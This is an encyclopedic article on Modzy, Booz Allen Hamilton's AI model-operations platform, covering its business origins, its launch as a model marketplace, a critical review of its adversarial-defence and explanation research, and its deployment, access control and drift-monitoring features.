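# Modzy: Booz Allen Hamilton's AI Model-Operations Platform and Its Spin-Out

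## Why Booz Allen built Modzy and what it launched in 2019

Modzy is a software platform that large organisations use to deploy trained artificial intelligence models, control who can use them and monitor how they perform. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, built the software and announced it on 4 November 2019. At first the firm presented it largely as a marketplace where agencies and companies could license models that others had trained. Booz Allen moved Modzy into a separate company in December 2021. Most of the public information about the product comes from Booz Allen, Modzy and their business partners, which all had a commercial interest in promoting it.

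### A firm that sells hours

Edwin Booz founded the firm in 1914, and it began working for the government in 1940, when it advised the Secretary of the Navy. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2020, during which Modzy launched, the firm took in $7.5 billion. Contracts whose final client was a US government agency brought in 96% of that, according to Booz Allen's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2020).

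Nearly all of the money pays for people's time. Under cost-reimbursable contracts, which made up 57% of revenue that year, the government repays the firm's allowable costs and adds a fee. Time-and-materials contracts (23%) pay a fixed rate for each hour of work. The remaining 20% came from fixed-price contracts, some of which also specify a number of labour hours. Booz Allen told investors that substantially all of its operating margin came from the labour of its own consulting staff, and that growth in this labour was the main driver of earnings. Excluding subcontractors and other expenses billed to clients, revenue was about $213,000 for each of the firm's 24,200 consultants. At that rate, another $100 million of this revenue would require roughly 470 more consultants.

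A software developer that licenses its product, by contrast, spends the money before any customer pays, and each further customer then costs little to serve. In a hypothetical case, a consulting firm charges $500,000 to build a custom model and keeps a tenth of it, about the same margin before interest, tax and depreciation that Booz Allen reported for the year. If ten agencies order much the same model, they pay $5 million and the firm keeps $500,000. If the firm instead spends $450,000 of its own money to build the model once and licenses it to each agency for $100,000, the ten agencies pay $1 million and the firm keeps $550,000, less sales and support costs. With only three customers, though, the firm would make $150,000 from consulting but lose $150,000 from licensing.

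A contractor that wants to sell the same software many times has a reason to develop it with its own money. When the government funds software under a contract, it generally obtains rights that let it pass the software to third parties, which Booz Allen warned could include competitors. In the same filing, the firm wrote of "building new business models, including ventures, partnerships, and product offerings", and of earning money from its intellectual property.

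Modzy fitted that plan, but it also competed, at least in principle, with the firm's usual business, because much of what a consulting firm sells is custom work for each department. In the launch statement from Booz Allen (2019), Josh Sullivan, the senior vice president who led Modzy, said the firm was "challenging the idea that AI has to be custom-built" for each department or project.

### From a laptop to a working system

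A model that gives good answers on a data scientist's computer still needs work before an agency can use it. Somebody has to package it with the software it depends on, so that it runs the same way on other machines. It needs an interface so that other programs can send it inputs and collect its outputs. The system has to cope when requests go from ten a day to ten a second, and it has to keep out unauthorized users. Somebody then has to monitor the model's accuracy, which may fall as the inputs change.

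Few people have all the skills these jobs require. Seth Clark, a senior associate at Booz Allen, told VentureBeat that the people who design models typically cannot put them into production, while the developers who run an organisation's systems know how to scale software but lack expertise in machine learning. The failures are also hard to spot. A broken model may return a default answer every time, and as Talagala (2020) pointed out, ordinary monitoring can register that as improved performance.

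By 2019, two names for the remedy were in use. *MLOps* (machine learning operations) borrows from DevOps, a movement of 2008 and 2009 that brought software developers together with the people who run their software and automated testing and release. *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2023) defines it as a set of practices and concepts, and a development culture, that covers a machine learning product from conception through deployment to monitoring. In the workflow the paper describes, a component monitors the deployed model and sends a signal that can start retraining when accuracy drops below a threshold or the incoming data shifts.

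The textbook chapter *ML Operations* dates the word "MLOps" to about 2018 and traces the problem behind it to a 2015 Google paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning. In February 2018 the start-up ParallelM (2018) launched a product called MLOps and claimed the word as its trademark, but others used it anyway. By July 2019 the OSCON open-source conference had a track on the subject, though its host, Nathan (2019), still wrote of "emerging practices" in *ML Ops Day, OSCON 2019*.

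*ModelOps* is the practice of deploying, tracking, controlling and retiring AI models, with less emphasis on how they are trained. IBM researchers used the name for a cloud-based system that managed models through their working life, which they presented at an engineering conference (Hummer, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2019, *ModelOps*). On 17 October 2019, eighteen days before Modzy's launch, a Chicago vendor called Open Data Group renamed itself ModelOp. The company argued that models, unlike conventional software, decay unless retrained, and that finished models often sat unused for six to twelve months before deployment (ModelOp, 2019).

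Sources define the relationship between ModelOps and MLOps differently. The research firm Gartner applies ModelOps to a wider range of systems than machine learning, including hand-written rules, whereas NVIDIA's *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* treats it as one category of tool within MLOps. Modzy's launch statement used neither term. Clark called the product a "machine learning operationalization platform", which places it closer to ModelOps because it mainly handled existing models.

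The share of models that never reach production is less certain than vendors suggest. A figure of 90% is often cited, but *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of engineers, describes it as anecdotal. A survey in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024) is better evidence, and in it fewer than half of projects went into production. The possible reasons it gives include infrastructure that did not suit the engineering teams and shortages of money and specialists. A platform like Modzy might help with infrastructure and perhaps with the shortage of specialists, but it can do little for a project that has run out of money or a model that was never worth deploying.

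### The launch of 4 November 2019

Booz Allen announced Modzy in Washington, at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia. *Booz Allen Creates ‘App Store’ for A.I* (Kahn, 2019) described a marketplace of pre-trained models for specific tasks, such as recognising buildings in aerial photographs, which customers would obtain under simple pay-to-use licences. The models would come from Booz Allen, clients such as the US military and the Department of Homeland Security, and commercial suppliers. The first outside suppliers to sign up were Hypergiant, Orbital Insight, AI.Reverie, Apptek, CrowdAI and Paravision.

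The catalogue resembled a phone's app store, with thumbnail images and a page for each model. Each page listed the data used to train the model, its scores on standard data sets and its weaknesses. One model measured roof areas from overhead images to help plan solar panels. It performed less well on cloudy days, as its page disclosed. Developers could copy sample code, try a model on their own data and stay on an old version if a new one worked worse for them. A review board inside Booz Allen decided which models to admit, using criteria that the firm did not publish.

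Josh Elliot, then Booz Allen's director of AI, told VentureBeat that customers could subscribe to the models they wanted and use them without limit during the subscription term. Models from outside vendors cost extra, according to TechTarget's *Booz Allen releases Modzy AI platform and marketplace*. Flat pricing makes budgets predictable, which suits government buyers, but the seller earns no more when a model becomes heavily used.

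Booz Allen also offered the platform itself, where customers could load their own models as well as licensed ones. It promised administrators control over who deployed and used each model, with records for later audit. This would help against what VentureBeat called "shadow AI", meaning models in use that management does not know about. The firm also promised "patent-pending" defences against poisoned data and adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The press release offered only "very early stage explainability", meaning explanations of why a model gave a particular answer.

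Almost nobody could use Modzy at launch. Organisations could request an invitation to an early access programme, and a supplier announced that the platform would be available to programme participants and the federal government in mid-2020.

Booz Allen called Modzy "first-of-its-kind", but Kahn noted that IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the rival consultancy Accenture already offered libraries of pre-trained models. Adelaide O'Brien, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, made the narrower claim to TechTarget that Modzy was new in combining a governed, defended platform with a marketplace open to other vendors. Booz Allen's launch statement also included a favourable quotation from her, so her view was not a detached one.

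Modzy's leaders came from the consulting side of Booz Allen. Sullivan ran analytics and data science at the firm. When Booz Allen later announced the spin-out, it called him chief executive and co-founder and named no other founder. Elliot and Clark did much of the explaining to the press. By August 2020, Elliot was a vice president of Booz Allen and Modzy's head of operations, according to *Modzy’s Josh Elliot on the Art of Buying AI* (Ziadeh, 2020).

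### Orbital Insight, a supplier of satellite-image models

Orbital Insight is an example of how the marketplace was supposed to work. The company sells analysis of satellite images and other location data. At the Nvidia conference, it demonstrated its car-counting algorithm on Marawi, Cairo, Damascus and other places that had seen conflict or economic swings. Counting vehicles on a road or in a market repeatedly over weeks gives an analyst a rough measure of activity in a place that is hard to visit.

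Without a marketplace, an intelligence agency that wanted a car counter might commission one. Under the terms Elliot and Clark described, the agency would instead find one in Modzy's catalogue, read about its performance and subscribe. It could then run the model on its own servers, which is important when the images are secret. Its developers would connect the model to the software its analysts already used, and its managers would have a record of who was running it.

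Orbital Insight (2019) said it and Booz Allen hoped to support the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Booz Allen already had all three as clients, according to its annual report, and about two-thirds of its employees held security clearances. For a small technology company, access to these agencies was probably worth more than the software. However, the announcement described only aims and reported no purchases by the three agencies.

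### The case for sharing models, and where it breaks down

Sullivan justified the marketplace by pointing to duplicated work at defence and intelligence agencies. "The same facial detection algorithm has been built in 30 different places," he told Kahn. Each agency paid again for similar work, and nobody could keep track of which models the government was using. Elliot and Clark reported the same pattern among Booz Allen's consulting clients. No outside count supports the number 30, but the firm was well placed to see the repetition and had little commercial reason to complain about it.

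An independent estimate supports the cost argument. Salesforce researchers, whose paper Kahn cited, estimated that adapting a popular pre-trained model to a new task could cost a few dollars in computing time, while training one from scratch could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The same researchers warned that a buyer often knows little about the data behind a pre-trained model and may inherit its biases. Kahn cited a model that the AI company DeepMind built to predict acute kidney injury. It was trained on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients are mostly men, and it performed far worse for women. DeepMind disclosed the weakness, and nobody had used the model outside the department. A hospital that bought a similar model without such a disclosure might never learn of the weakness.

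Later research on the same illness found that one model lost accuracy at new hospitals while another did not. In *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, researchers in Taiwan tested a model from one hospital at four others. Its score was the chance that it ranks a patient who develops the injury above one who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.911 at the original hospital, between 0.812 and 0.865 at three of the others, and 0.760 at the fourth, where it caught only 55% of cases. *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2020) tested another single-centre model on about 500,000 admissions to six American hospitals and found that it worked about as well elsewhere as it did where it was developed. A buyer cannot tell in advance whether a model will stay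 accurate in a new setting. The same presumably goes for a car-counting model used with a new sensor or on an unfamiliar landscape.

Booz Allen's two answers were detailed listings and retraining. The listings resemble the "model cards" that researchers from Google and the University of Toronto had proposed in 2018. But a listing reports how a model performed on the supplier's data, and the Salesforce researchers had already objected that such cards do not guarantee safe use on anyone else's. Sullivan expected most clients to train a model further on their own data before using it. TechTarget reported that the platform included tools to "build or tweak models", but VentureBeat listed retraining by customers as something Modzy might begin to offer over the following year. Until it did, a customer whose data differed from the supplier's would need its own specialists to retrain the model, or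 would have to hire some from a firm such as Booz Allen, whose main business was supplying them.

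## How Modzy's researchers explained predictions and defended models

At Modzy's launch, Booz Allen promised defences against adversarial inputs and an early form of explanation for predictions. Arash Rahnama, who published first as a Booz Allen employee and later under Modzy's name, co-wrote the main papers behind both. The defence limits how much a small change to an input can alter a neural network's output. The explanation method attacks the network and uses the result to mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the prediction.

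A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function. An image classifier ends with one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Someone who has the weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error. Shifting all the pixels slightly in those directions often changes the prediction, though the picture looks the same to a person.

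Researchers usually limit the attacker to changes below a set size, written ε. Rahnama's defence measures size by the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, changing four pixel values by 0.05 each gives a total change of 0.1. The fast gradient method (FGM) makes the whole change in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε.

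### Limiting how far a change can spread

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed their defence from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft stable under disturbance. They treated each layer as a separate system and applied a stability condition from Lyapunov theory, which is more than a century old. If Δu is a change in a system's input and Δy is the resulting change in its output, the condition is

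Δu·Δy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0

where the double bars mean ℓ2 size, and δ and ν are numbers that the designer chooses. Suppose δ is positive and ν is not negative. Since Δu·Δy can never exceed ‖Δu‖ × ‖Δy‖, the condition implies that δ‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δu‖ × ‖Δy‖. Dividing both sides by δ‖Δy‖ gives

‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δu‖ / δ

The factor 1/δ is called the gain. If δ is 0.8, the gain is 1.25, and an input change of size 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.125. A larger δ gives a tighter limit.

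To make a layer meet the condition, the researchers capped its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can multiply the size of a change in its input. Weights that double one number and halve another have a spectral norm of 2, because an attacker can put the whole change into the number that doubles. The cap is 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ, which is 1.77 for a layer with δ = 0.92 and ν = 0.27. Training penalises weights whose spectral norm exceeds the cap.

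Earlier defences of this type used the same cap for every layer. Rahnama and his co-authors chose each cap separately, because their analysis suggested that the first and last layers affect robustness most and that the middle layers can have looser caps. One of their three-layer networks had caps of 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01. Tight caps make it harder for a network to learn. With a cap of 1 on every layer, an image classifier got only 44% of unaltered test images right, against 74% for versions with separately tuned caps. But a uniform cap of 2 also reached 74%, and under the strongest PGD attack it scored 50.0%, about two points below the best separate caps. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a sensible cap, and less from varying it by layer.

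### Accuracy under attack

Rahnama and colleagues tested the defence on four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The PGD attack ran for 100 steps. The table compares undefended networks with the defended version that did best at the highest attack strength.

| Images and network | Attack | Undefended, ε = 0.1 | Defended, ε = 0.1 | Undefended, ε = 0.4 | Defended, ε = 0.4 |
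|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, AlexNet | PGD | 73.0% | 72.0% | 36.7% | 51.0% |
| SVHN, ResNet | PGD | 85.0% | 86.2% | 43.1% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | FGM | 57% | 61% | 34% | 38% |

On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the defended network scored about 93% under PGD, compared with 90% for one trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

With capped weights, the CIFAR10 network gained 14 points under the strongest attack and nothing under the weakest. The two ResNets gained less, which fits the paper's analysis. A ResNet adds each block's input directly to its output, so an attacker's change can bypass the capped weights. An older defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images as well as clean ones. On CIFAR10 at ε = 0.4, it reached 57.3% by itself, better than the caps alone, and the two together reached 64.3%.

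The researchers also tried the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the network. On CIFAR10 it cut accuracy to 26.5% for the undefended network and 33.5% for the best defended one. On MNIST one of the defended networks did slightly worse than the undefended one. The researchers took the attack's settings from a software tutorial. With gentler settings even the undefended CIFAR10 network kept 71.7% accuracy, which shows that a weak attack can make a defence look strong.

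Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff had already written in a workshop paper, *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), that careful evaluation had routinely found heuristic defences ineffective. The paper's proof covered only attacks that change every input value by the same amount, which in an image brightens or darkens the whole picture. Specialists now expect researchers to test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit that particular defence, but the second 2019 paper used standard attacks.

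### The word "guarantee"

Modzy claimed much more in its marketing than these results showed. In *What are Adversarial AI Attacks and How Do We Combat Them?* (2021), the company said its robust models were based on Lyapunov theory and "guarantee high performance and resilience against adversarial AI". It also said that changing a few pixels would not affect the models' decisions.

A limit on output change protects a prediction only if the gap between the top two scores is large enough. Suppose a classifier gives "truck" a score of 2.0 and "car" a score of 1.7. An attacker can make the scores equal by lowering the first and raising the second by 0.15 each, an output change of size 0.21. With the gain of 1.25 from the earlier example, an input change of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.125, so the label cannot change. An input change of 0.2 could move the output by 0.25, so the label might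 change. Shrinking the weights and constants of the last layer does not help, because it shrinks the gap between the scores in the same proportion. A guarantee for a particular image therefore requires both the gap and the gain. The 2019 paper certifies no individual predictions and leaves working out a network's worst-case vulnerability to future research.

The limit on output change has problems of its own. For a whole network, Rahnama and colleagues derived a slightly looser version:

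‖Δy‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ) × ε²

For their MNIST network with δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the factor in brackets is 1.89, so an attack of size 0.1 should move the output by no more than 0.138. The average change they measured was 0.244. The paper still reports that the bounds were never violated, because the limits printed beside the measurements use ε where the formula has ε², which gives a limit of 0.435.

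The cause is probably the proof of the cap, which treats a layer's spectral norm as roughly equal to its own square. A layer at the 1.77 cap can stretch a change by 1.77, whereas the gain for its δ of 0.92 should be 1.09. The proof for the whole network also requires a matrix built from the chosen settings to be positive definite, and the matrix in the paper's worked example fails that test. (Its first two diagonal entries, 0.03 and 1.24, would need a product above 0.25.)

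A cruder limit does hold, because a network can amplify a change to its input by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. If training kept all three layers of the MNIST network within their caps of 1.83, an attack of size 0.1 could move the output by at most 0.61. The measured change is well below that limit and only a fifth of the 1.233 measured in the undefended network, so the training did make the output steadier. But a limit of 0.61 protects only predictions with a wide gap between the top two scores.

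The attacks in these tests were also small. A CIFAR10 image contains 3,072 colour values, which the researchers scaled to a range of 1. Spread evenly, the largest attack would change each value by less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, more than four times as large as that attack. The tests therefore don't support the claim about a few pixels, and the workshop paper cites research in which altering one pixel fooled a standard network.

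The analysis does not cover other threats. In December 2020, Modzy (2020) announced that its adversarial defence could stop physical tampering, data poisoning and model theft, and named two techniques, Robustnet and Theriac. Robustnet "leverages control theory" to train networks, so it is almost certainly the 2019 method or derived from it. Limiting a network's response to small input changes does not stop somebody from corrupting its training data, or from copying it by sending many queries and recording the answers. Theriac may have dealt with some of these threats, but the company described it only as a mixture of behaviour analysis, back propagation and filtering, and gave no test results.

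### AXAI: using an attack to explain a prediction

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, put attacks to a different use. An attack changes some parts of an input more than others, and they argued that the parts it changes most are the ones the network relies on. They called their method Adversarial Explanations for Artificial Intelligence, or AXAI. For an image, it works as follows:

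1. Attack the image with PGD and record how much each pixel value changed.
2. Keep only the strongest changes. Since an attack can raise or lower a value, this means the highest 15% and the lowest 15%.
3. Divide the original image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
4. For each segment, divide the number of kept pixels by the total number of pixels to get its density.
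5. Show the user the K segments with the highest densities, where the user chooses K.

Ranking segments by density keeps large ones from coming first just because of their size. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the segment around one eye might have 80 pixels and a segment of sky 2,000. If step 2 keeps 60 pixels in the eye and 400 in the sky, the eye's density is 75% and the sky's is 20%, so AXAI ranks the eye first even though the sky has more kept pixels.

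The same procedure works on other data that can be sensibly divided up. For a film review that called a work "a long, unfunny" sitcom, AXAI highlighted "unfunny" as the main reason for a negative rating. Rahnama and Tseng also ran it on a model that finds buildings in overhead images, a task included in Modzy's launch catalogue. AXAI highlighted buildings but not roads or empty ground.

An AXAI explanation shows what separates the predicted class from the most similar other class, because the attack pushes the image towards that other class. In one example, a network recognised a convertible, and the attack changed its answer to "sports car". AXAI highlighted the doors. Wheels also help to identify a car, but both classes have them, so changing them would have done little to switch the answer. With a different list of classes, the same photograph could produce a different explanation. The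 researchers consider this an advantage, and it is one for a user who wants to know why the model chose "convertible" over "sports car", but it could mislead somebody who wants to know which features the model uses to recognise a car.

### Do the strongest changes mark the important features?

To test the 15% thresholds, Rahnama and Tseng attacked two groups of features separately. When they attacked the 30% that had changed most, accuracy fell to 16% for a CIFAR10 network and 7% for an ImageNet network. When they attacked the other 70%, accuracy was 78% and 88%, respectively.

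This is weaker evidence that the network relied on those features for its original answer. PGD puts its largest changes where they raise the error most, so attacking the same places again should do the most damage. The two attacks may also have differed in total size. The researchers found that the changes roughly follow a bell curve, with heavier tails. If they followed one exactly, the largest 30% of them would account for nearly four-fifths of the attack's squared size. The paper does not specify whether the second round of attacks corrected for this.

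They also argued that the method is consistent because the pattern of changes looks much the same across images. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between the images' average changes. This is not surprising, since the increases and decreases cancel out, leaving every average close to zero. The result helps justify using the same cut-off for every image, but it is not evidence that the marked pixels are the right ones.

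### Speed and faithfulness

Rahnama and Tseng compared AXAI with two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides different segments of an image, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. The segments with large coefficients become the explanation. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff. They used a version of SHAP that estimates those shares from the network's gradients.

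On a laptop processor, AXAI took 6.6 seconds, SHAP 35 and LIME 105. On a data-centre graphics chip, they took 1.7, 3.8 and 5.8 seconds. These times must be for a single image, although the paper describes them as timings for the entire test dataset. ImageNet's test data runs to tens of thousands of images, and a laptop could not attack each one 20 times in 6.6 seconds. LIME's 105 seconds is about right for the 1,000 altered copies it used to explain one image.

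Modzy advertised the method as the fastest in the world and five times faster than the leading technique. The laptop comparison with SHAP supports the fivefold claim (35 divided by 6.6 is 5.3), but on the graphics chip the method was only 2.2 times faster than SHAP. The paper did not time other quick methods that need only one backward pass through the network to calculate its gradients.

Speed matters if a customer wants an explanation with every prediction, but it is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network reached its answer. A program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be even faster, but its explanations would not depend on the network at all. Similarity between the three methods' pictures does not establish faithfulness either. All three highlighted the eyes of an Egyptian cat, for example, which looks sensible to a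 person but does not show that the network used the eyes. Some of the resemblance between AXAI's and LIME's results was also built in, because both methods divided the images with the same segmentation algorithm.

The best evidence that AXAI's explanations are faithful to the network is a blurring test. The researchers reasoned that if the highlighted segments matter to the network, removing them should make it fail. Blurring the top five segments in each ImageNet test image reduced accuracy to 43%, while blurring the sixth to tenth instead lowered it by 22%. The researchers did not report the starting accuracy, but this type of network typically gets about 73% on ImageNet, so the first drop was probably around 30 points. The segments that AXAI ranked higher therefore seem to matter more.

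The test lacks a control. Blurring any five segments would do some harm, because it removes information and because the network never trained on partly blurred pictures. Without a figure for five random segments of similar size, nobody can tell how much of the 30 points is due to AXAI's choice of segments. The researchers also did not run the test on LIME and SHAP, so it cannot show whether AXAI is faster but less faithful. Researchers now usually expect both comparisons. AXAI passed a reasonable first test, and its explanations are best used as hints about where to look for a problem.

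### What the product contained

Modzy's statements link the research to the product, but there is less technical evidence for that link. The 2021 article on attacks described the Lyapunov-based training as the company's practice for its own robust models, but did not identify those models or give their accuracy under attack. A later sales page promised that a "patented adversarial defense solution ensures your models are robust", but it also gave no figures.

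The defence also could not have protected every model on the platform. Its caps apply during training, so a finished model from Orbital Insight or a customer would not benefit unless someone retrained it with them. For those models, Modzy would have had to rely on other measures, such as the scanning of incoming data that it also advertised.

The December 2020 announcement presented the explanation method AXAI as part of the product. Six months later, in *What is Explainable AI?* (2021), Modzy wrote that it used LIME and had built it into a model that recognises cars. The article mentioned "LIME and others" but did not name AXAI. In *Explainable AI with MLOps powered by NetApp and Modzy*, Sathish Thyagarajan of the data-storage company NetApp, a Modzy partner, listed LIME and SHAP as supported methods. His article is undated but probably comes from about November 2022, when he and two Modzy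 employees wrote a white paper on the same partnership (Thyagarajan, Clark and Lloyd, *MLOps powered by NetApp and Modzy*).

The patent on AXAI, *Methods and systems for explaining a decision process* (Rahnama-Moghaddam and Tseng, 2022), describes nearly the same procedure as the paper, except that the software displays every segment above a density threshold instead of the top K. Booz Allen applied for the patent in May 2020 and received it in September 2022, nine months after the spin-out. The patent listing still names Booz Allen as the owner, though Modzy may have had a licence. The patent does not prove that anyone shipped the invention.

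The platform's design makes it hard to tell from outside whether its models used AXAI. According to the product's technical reference, *Explainability*, each model that offers explanations has its own built-in algorithm. For an image, the model returns its prediction with a mask of the pixels that influenced it. For text, it returns a score for each word. Either AXAI or LIME could produce this output. When Modzy introduced a new standard package for models, it credited its research group, Modzy Labs, with work on explanations, and it also let customers supply their own method. AXAI may well have run inside some of Modzy's own models, but there is stronger evidence that customers could use LIME.

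## From marketplace to platform: deployment, governance and monitoring

Customers could load their own models into Modzy from the start, but in 2019 Booz Allen promoted it mainly as a place to license models built by others. Over the next four years the emphasis reversed. By August 2020 Ziadeh was calling Modzy an "artificial intelligence software platform". Modzy's January 2021 home page, *ModelOps Platform for AI at Scale*, offered visitors a way to deploy their own models or subscribe to pre-trained ones. It listed five commercial industries ahead of government.

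Releases of the company's Python toolkit help to date the platform's later features, though its web pages may have offered some of them earlier. The earliest release listed in piwheels' *modzy-sdk*, from 20 November 2020, let a program look up a model, send it data and collect the results. By April 2022 the toolkit also had commands for Modzy Edge, which runs models on devices near the data. By December 2022 a program could deploy a customer's own model with a single command. In September 2023 the company was a partner of an industry summit on edge AI, according to Edge Infrastructure Review's *Modzy becomes an AI Hardware & Edge AI summit partner*.

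Modzy attributed part of the move to its clients, who often wanted to process streams of data on edge devices. Giving the marketplace less prominence also makes commercial sense, because a buyer that retrains a licensed model on its own data then has its own model to manage, and may need the platform for longer than it needs the marketplace.

### One model's path through the platform

A customer's data scientist who had trained a model to find buildings in overhead images, for example, would first package it in a container, which holds the model and the software it depends on. Modzy could run the model regardless of how it worked, the company explained in HackerNoon's *What are the relevant updates in Modzy 2.0 container template*, as long as the container responded to a standard set of requests, such as loading the model or running an input. The first version of this standard used ordinary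 web requests. The second used gRPC, a protocol that lets both sides keep sending data over one open connection, which suits video and sensor feeds.

Many data scientists have never built a container, so Modzy offered converters for models trained in Amazon's SageMaker or saved with the open-source tool MLflow. It described these converters in HackerNoon's *How to containerize and deploy AI models using Modzy*. Modzy also maintained Chassis, a free tool that automatically builds containers for the x86 processors common in servers and the ARM processors common in small devices.

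Next, the data scientist registers the model. Modzy's *Model Deployment* lists 17 steps for this, including attaching the container, setting time limits, writing release notes and adding a statement on transparency and bias. During registration, the platform loads the model and runs it on a test file. The last step activates that version of the model. A visibility setting determines whether everyone, one account, one team or only the owner can see the model.

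The two tests establish that the model starts and returns an output, but they do not measure its accuracy, and the performance figures are whatever the data scientist enters. The single-command route has fewer requirements. The code that Modzy published for it requires only a container, a name, a version number and a sample input, and the performance summary is optional. A customer could therefore put a model into service with no record of how well it works, unless the customer's own rules forbade that. But the company promised to vet each marketplace model and to supply details of its training data and performance.

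An analyst's program can now call the model by sending the images, or their location in cloud storage or a database, with the model's identifier and version number. Because the request specifies a version, a new release does not affect the program's results until someone updates that number. Modzy calls each request a job, and a job can contain many inputs.

Inputs wait in one queue per model, according to Modzy's *Jobs*. Every ten seconds the platform reassigns its processing engines, which run the models. If there are more engines than queues, the platform divides them in proportion to the number of inputs waiting. If 80 images were waiting for the building detector and 20 documents for a translation model, the detector would get eight of ten engines and the translator two. If engines are scarce, the models with the oldest inputs go first.

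For each input, the platform records the status, the engine that ran it, start and end times, queue time and model run time. In the sample record in Modzy's *Get results*, from October 2021, the input spent about five times as long in the queue as in the model. The job's overall status is less informative, because a job counts as "completed" if at least one input succeeded. A batch of 100 images could carry that label after 99 failures, so an operator also has to check the count of failed inputs.

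### Access, audit and cost

In Washington Technology's *Why Booz Allen sees spinouts as part of its strategy* (2021), Booz Allen executive vice president Frank DiGiammarino said the government was interested in such records partly because agencies deploying more models were working out how to manage and govern them. Governance in Modzy consisted mostly of permissions and logs. Each user or application had an API key, a credential that the platform checked on every call, and each key had one or more roles. Modzy supplied six predefined roles and let customers define others.

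| Role | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Platform administrator | Manages all users, keys and roles; downloads audit logs |
| Team administrator | Approves, rejects and disables models; sees the team's audit details |
| Data scientist | Deploys, updates and runs models; edits drift settings |
| Developer | Runs models and connects them to other software |
| Auditor | Views activity across the whole platform but cannot change anything |
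| Project key | Runs jobs for an application |

These roles let an organisation separate the person who builds a model from the person who approves it. The separation is incomplete, because a data scientist can also edit the drift settings and so may be able to adjust the alarm on their own model.

For each key, the platform logs the models used, the number of jobs requested and the time of last activity. This helps an organisation find a model that nobody uses, or a key whose use has suddenly increased. But the log can't distinguish between people who share a key. If 500 employees use an application that calls Modzy through one project key, the application has to record who requested what.

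There is less evidence that Modzy reported costs. The company promised in its marketing that leaders could monitor the costs of AI, but the dashboard in Modzy's *Projects* shows processor use, predictions made, average latency and drift, with no sums of money. A finance department could estimate costs from processor use if it knew what its hardware cost to run.

### How drift detection works

If the building detector learned from pictures of a city on clear days, images taken at night or over farmland may confuse it. In HackerNoon's *Approaching the issue of data drift detection*, Modzy described a way to detect such a change inside the neural network. Each layer's output for an image is a list of features, and images that look alike to the network get similar lists. The method has five steps:

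1. Run the training images through the network and record their features at several layers.
2. Group those features into clusters, one for each class.
3. Measure how far the training images lie from the clusters.
4. Measure how far the customer's new images lie from the same clusters.
5. Compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test.

Modzy's programming reference, *Model drift*, lists an average chi-squared value and an average p-value among the results. Chi-squared measures the gap between expected and observed counts. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. Neither account gives the full formula or the alert threshold, so the numbers below illustrate the general technique, not Modzy's own calculation.

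Suppose that 60% of the training images lie near a cluster, 30% lie at a middling distance and 10% lie far away. Of 100 new images, 52 are near, 32 are in the middle and 16 are far. Without drift one would expect about 60, 30 and 10, so

χ² = (52 − 60)²/60 + (32 − 30)²/30 + (16 − 10)²/10 = 1.07 + 0.13 + 3.60 = 4.8

With three groups, that corresponds to a p-value of 0.09. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, so the customary threshold of 0.05 would not trigger an alert. If 1,000 new images arrived in the same proportions, chi-squared would rise to 48 and the p-value would fall below one in ten billion, although the images had drifted exactly as much as before. The test can therefore trigger alerts about trivial changes in a heavily used model and miss large drift in a rarely used one.

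Averaging p-values can also hide a problem. If nine comparisons give p-values of 0.5 and the tenth, made after a sensor change, gives almost zero, the average is 0.45, which looks harmless. The average chi-squared value would rise from about 1.4 to 6, so an operator would need to look at both averages.

### A model that passes every check and is still wrong

If the people who labelled the training images overlooked buildings with grass roofs, the detector will learn to miss them too. It will miss them in new images even when an authorised analyst runs an approved version, every call succeeds and the log is complete. The drift score will be low because the new images closely resemble the old ones. The original test score may also look good if the test images have the same faulty labels.

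The right answer can also change while the images stay the same. *What is model drift?*, by Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, counts changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs as drift. If an agency decides that ruins no longer count as buildings, the detector's answers about ruins immediately become wrong, and comparing image features would not reveal it. Modzy nevertheless wrote that its drift measure could serve as a measure of reliability. Low drift only means that the new data resembles the training data, on which the model may already have been unreliable.

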